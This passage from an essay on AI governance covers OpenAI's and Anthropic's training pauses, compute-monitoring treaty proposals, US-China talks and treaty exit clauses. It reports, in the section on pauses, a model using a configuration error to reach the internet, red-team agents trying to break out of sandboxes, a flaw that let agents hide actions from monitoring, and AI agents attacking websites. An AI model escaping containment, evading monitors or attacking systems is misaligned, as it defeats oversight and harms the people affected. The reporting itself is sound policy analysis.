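Hatz describes an alternative based on sabotage, called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, in which states deter one another from seeking dominance by threatening to attack the computing infrastructure that AI depends on. The bombing of Iran's enrichment plants is a poor precedent, because Iran had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with. The United States and China both have them, so threatening a covert cyberattack is more credible than threatening an air strike. Another study that Hatz reviews suggests that states should threaten to retaliate for attacks on their AI infrastructure, which would make sabotage riskier and less useful for enforcing a ban.

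Companies also face a legal obstacle that states do not. If competitors agree to slow down, a court might treat them as a cartel. According to UA.News, OpenAI has asked members of Congress whether a joint slowdown would be lawful.

### Pauses and resumptions

Developers paused in 2026 without waiting for their rivals. In September, OpenAI stopped training its most capable models after one of them used a configuration error to get limited access to the internet. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that the company had teams of AI agents try to break out of their restricted environments and fixed the flaws they found. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that training resumed on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began.

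The repairs may not have been complete. On 22 October two outside groups, METR and Redwood Research, reported weaknesses they had found earlier in the year, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI told the groups it had fixed every weakness affecting its production safeguards, but they had not checked this. By late November OpenAI had released two more models, thezvi noted in *AI #196*.

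Anthropic's pause is longer and did not follow an accident. The company has postponed the main training of its next flagship model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to strengthen safeguards. It moved dozens of engineers from improving capabilities to work such as safety and monitoring, and is moving more than 100 other employees. Smaller-scale research continues, so the company loses less than six weeks of progress.

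Both pauses fit the cultural account. These companies have built their budgets, careers and reputations around training better models, so they treat a safety problem as a fault to repair before they carry on. However, an explanation based on commercial demand predicts much the same behavior, and nobody has studied these companies as closely as Legro studied the armed services of the 1930s.

The culture may also be changing. Axios reports that many employees at both companies believe their most powerful internal models are no longer safe to release, and that some want to stop training new ones. Amodei has said he will extend the delay if he is dissatisfied with progress on security by January. A long extension that weakens Anthropic's position would suggest that its culture can sustain restraint. If training resumes on schedule, that will support the prediction in the table, but it could also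 mean the safeguards are ready.

### Counting chips

Vaynman and Volpe expected AI to be among the hardest technologies to limit. Scher and colleagues propose a treaty that would address this difficulty by monitoring hardware. Training a frontier model takes thousands of specialized chips, which are expensive and come from a concentrated supply chain. Governments would locate existing chips and track new ones, and nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 H100s, a widely used Nvidia chip, outside a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025.

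At first, inspectors would need continuous physical access to the chips to tell whether someone was training a new model or running an old one. The data centres they visited would also hold company secrets and perhaps military work. Scher and colleagues admit that verification could leak sensitive information, which is the problem that Coe and Vaynman think makes arms control rare.

Better training methods are a more serious weakness. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the number of operations needed to reach a given level of capability falls to a third each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10²⁴ operations to train today would take fewer than 10²² in a little over four years, too few to require monitoring. Progress can also come in jumps. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the number of operations about sevenfold, a reduction that would take nearly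 two years at the ordinary rate.

This is why the treaty would restrict research as well as chips. Scher and colleagues argue that governments could check on researchers through intelligence work, interviews and whistleblowers, because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills. The Soviet biological programme is a discouraging precedent, because thousands of scientists kept its full extent secret for years. AI researchers in the United States move between companies and speak publicly far more freely, but a government determined to cheat could stop its own researchers from doing so.

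Governments also have no agreed way to measure what they would be limiting. OpenAI has proposed perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next piece of text, but Pachocki concedes that developers calculate it differently. Rendall and colleagues point out that AI is harder to count than aircraft or missiles. An agreement could instead limit computing operations, which are easier to count, but a fixed limit would allow more capable systems every year.

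### Seven months ahead

Very few companies can train a frontier model. Finke assumes that American models are about seven months ahead of Chinese ones, and Scher and colleagues estimate that the United States would gain about six months by pausing alone. If China paused too, the next competitor would probably need a couple of years to catch up. These figures show how soon the members of a pause would start to lose their lead, not how soon a competitor would reach superintelligence.

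The small number of developers makes a short pause easier to arrange than most weapons treaties. A few more developers would add little risk of a breach over six months but a great deal over fifty years.

The number of actors able to train advanced AI is unlikely to stay small. Uranium is still hard to enrich, but the cost of training a model of a given capability falls every year. Scher and colleagues warn that if this trend continued, ordinary consumer computers could eventually become dangerous. Training DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B took more operations than the proposed limit would allow, and anyone can download both models, so a ban on new training would not remove the copies people already have.

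### What governments had agreed by December

On 29 September the White House and six companies signed a voluntary accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). At a meeting on 3 December the companies agreed to hire outside auditors by the end of the year to monitor model safety, and to have minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). These commitments don't limit what a company may train, but they could help a later agreement that does, because auditors already working inside a company could check whether it was keeping to the limit.

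The United States and China also agreed in September to start a dialogue on superintelligence. The US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said in November that the two countries would share methods for testing models before release and set up a direct channel to warn each other of serious incidents, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). When Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, they agreed on "minimum guardrails" but did not define superintelligence, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026).

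Bessent gave the only clear rule to come out of the Trump-Xi meeting, saying both leaders agreed that no major military operation should begin without human involvement (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Xi said AI must always remain under human control, according to the Chinese state newspaper Global Times (*Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations*, 2026). These statements concern the use of AI and don't restrict what either government can build.

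Neither government has behaved as if it expects a ban. Three days before the summit, the United States further restricted Chinese access to advanced chips, and afterwards Bessent said American developers had to keep their lead. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row* reports that China threatened countermeasures. Rendall and colleagues do not think China is racing to superintelligence yet, but restrictions like these could persuade China that the United States is racing.

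Nuclear history suggests that a permanent American lead would be a poor basis for an agreement. In the 1940s the United States proposed international control of atomic energy under the Baruch Plan. According to a study cited by Hatz, the Soviet Union rejected it as an attempt to preserve American dominance. The same study argues that the Non-Proliferation Treaty became possible only once each superpower could destroy the other and both wanted to stop the bomb spreading. Scher and colleagues accept that the United States would lose its lead in AI under their proposed treaty, which is one reason China might sign it and the present US government would not.

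A disaster could change what both governments want. Chesterman argues that major changes in international institutions require a crisis, as the League of Nations required the First World War. In 2026, AI agents attacked the software platform Hugging Face and broke into American and Australian government websites. A voluntary accord followed, but no new federal law, so changing what the two governments want would probably take a much worse incident.

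### How an agreement would end

Scher and colleagues rely mainly on verification and on keeping the number of capable actors small. States in the coalition would restrict exports of chips and chip-making equipment to outsiders. They would respond to violations with diplomacy and sanctions, and could then disrupt a dangerous project directly. Restrictions might end once researchers had a years-long record of solving alignment problems (making AI reliably pursue the aims people intend) and agreed that their methods worked, and once governments had strong controls on misuse.

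Finke starts instead with how states would leave an agreement. He looked at agreements including the Washington Naval Treaty, the Non-Proliferation Treaty and the Biological Weapons Convention, and found none that specifies when its purpose has been achieved and it should end. They mainly set out what happens if a member wants to leave early.

He recommends a fixed period of restraint, during which a new organization would work out the conditions for relaxing the limits. A member could withdraw in extraordinary circumstances on four months' notice. He chose four months because that is about the shortest time anyone has taken to build a data centre for frontier AI, so members would have time to respond if an outsider started building one.

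The departures from the mine ban and the naval treaties suggest that this exit is risky. With four months' notice, a government that decided it was falling behind could resume training within half a year. But a treaty without an exit might never gain the members it needs, and a state that felt trapped could cheat. Even without an exit clause, Finke notes, international law may let a state withdraw if circumstances change fundamentally, for example because a non-member is about to overtake the members.

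A fixed end date also lets developers spend the pause preparing for a burst of training afterwards. This is less of a problem for a short pause meant to repair safeguards, because the repairs remain in place.

Finke assumes that members could not shut down one another's chips and would comply mainly for fear of losing their reputation. Concern for reputation has restrained governments, as it did Eisenhower in Korea, but rarely when they thought their survival was at stake. If Finke is right about the incentives, his agreement should hold for a limited period and become fragile as soon as one member expects a decisive gain from leaving.

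### The ranking for a short pause

The organizational culture account predicts the most about pauses of weeks or months. Both companies paused without any promise from their rivals and described the pause as time to repair or strengthen safeguards. The evidence is thin because it covers only two companies in one autumn.

Fear of losing ground to a rival ranks second. It did not prevent these pauses, but it explains why companies want a law that binds everyone before they slow down for longer. The number of capable actors ranks third because it sets a rough limit on how long a pause can last before outsiders catch up.

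Verification ranks fourth because cheating for a few months brings only a limited gain, and a company can let a few outside experts watch without opening every data centre in the country. The norm life cycle explains how slowing down became a respectable idea, but does little to predict when a company will slow down. Demand matters less than it did for weapons, since a developer that pauses still expects to sell its next model. Stigma ranks last because companies have paused while the public and investors kept buying their products.

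### The ranking for a permanent ban

A permanent ban would depend most on demand for the technology, as weapons bans did. Governments and companies expect enormous gains from more capable AI, and the US government openly wants to stay ahead. That demand could fall if leaders believed that superintelligence would probably escape their control. Convincing evidence of this danger would help a ban more than any treaty clause, because governments don't want a weapon that is as likely to destroy them as their enemies.

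Verification ranks second, because a ban on development invites secret cheating. The number of capable actors ranks third, though it was near the bottom in the ranking for weapons, because a single successful project to build superintelligence might endanger everyone, whereas one state's gas did little to endanger other states.

Fear of retaliation falls to fourth because it deters cheating only while others can still reverse a cheat's lead. Stigma is fifth on present evidence, though it could matter more if training methods improved until a small group could build a dangerous system on ordinary computers. Inspectors could then do little, and a ban would depend largely on whether people with the necessary skills refused to do the work and reported colleagues who did it.

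The norm life cycle ranks sixth, because a treaty signed by a hundred countries would have little effect without the United States and China. The culture of today's developers ranks last, because a ban lasting decades would have to outlast the companies that now lead the field.
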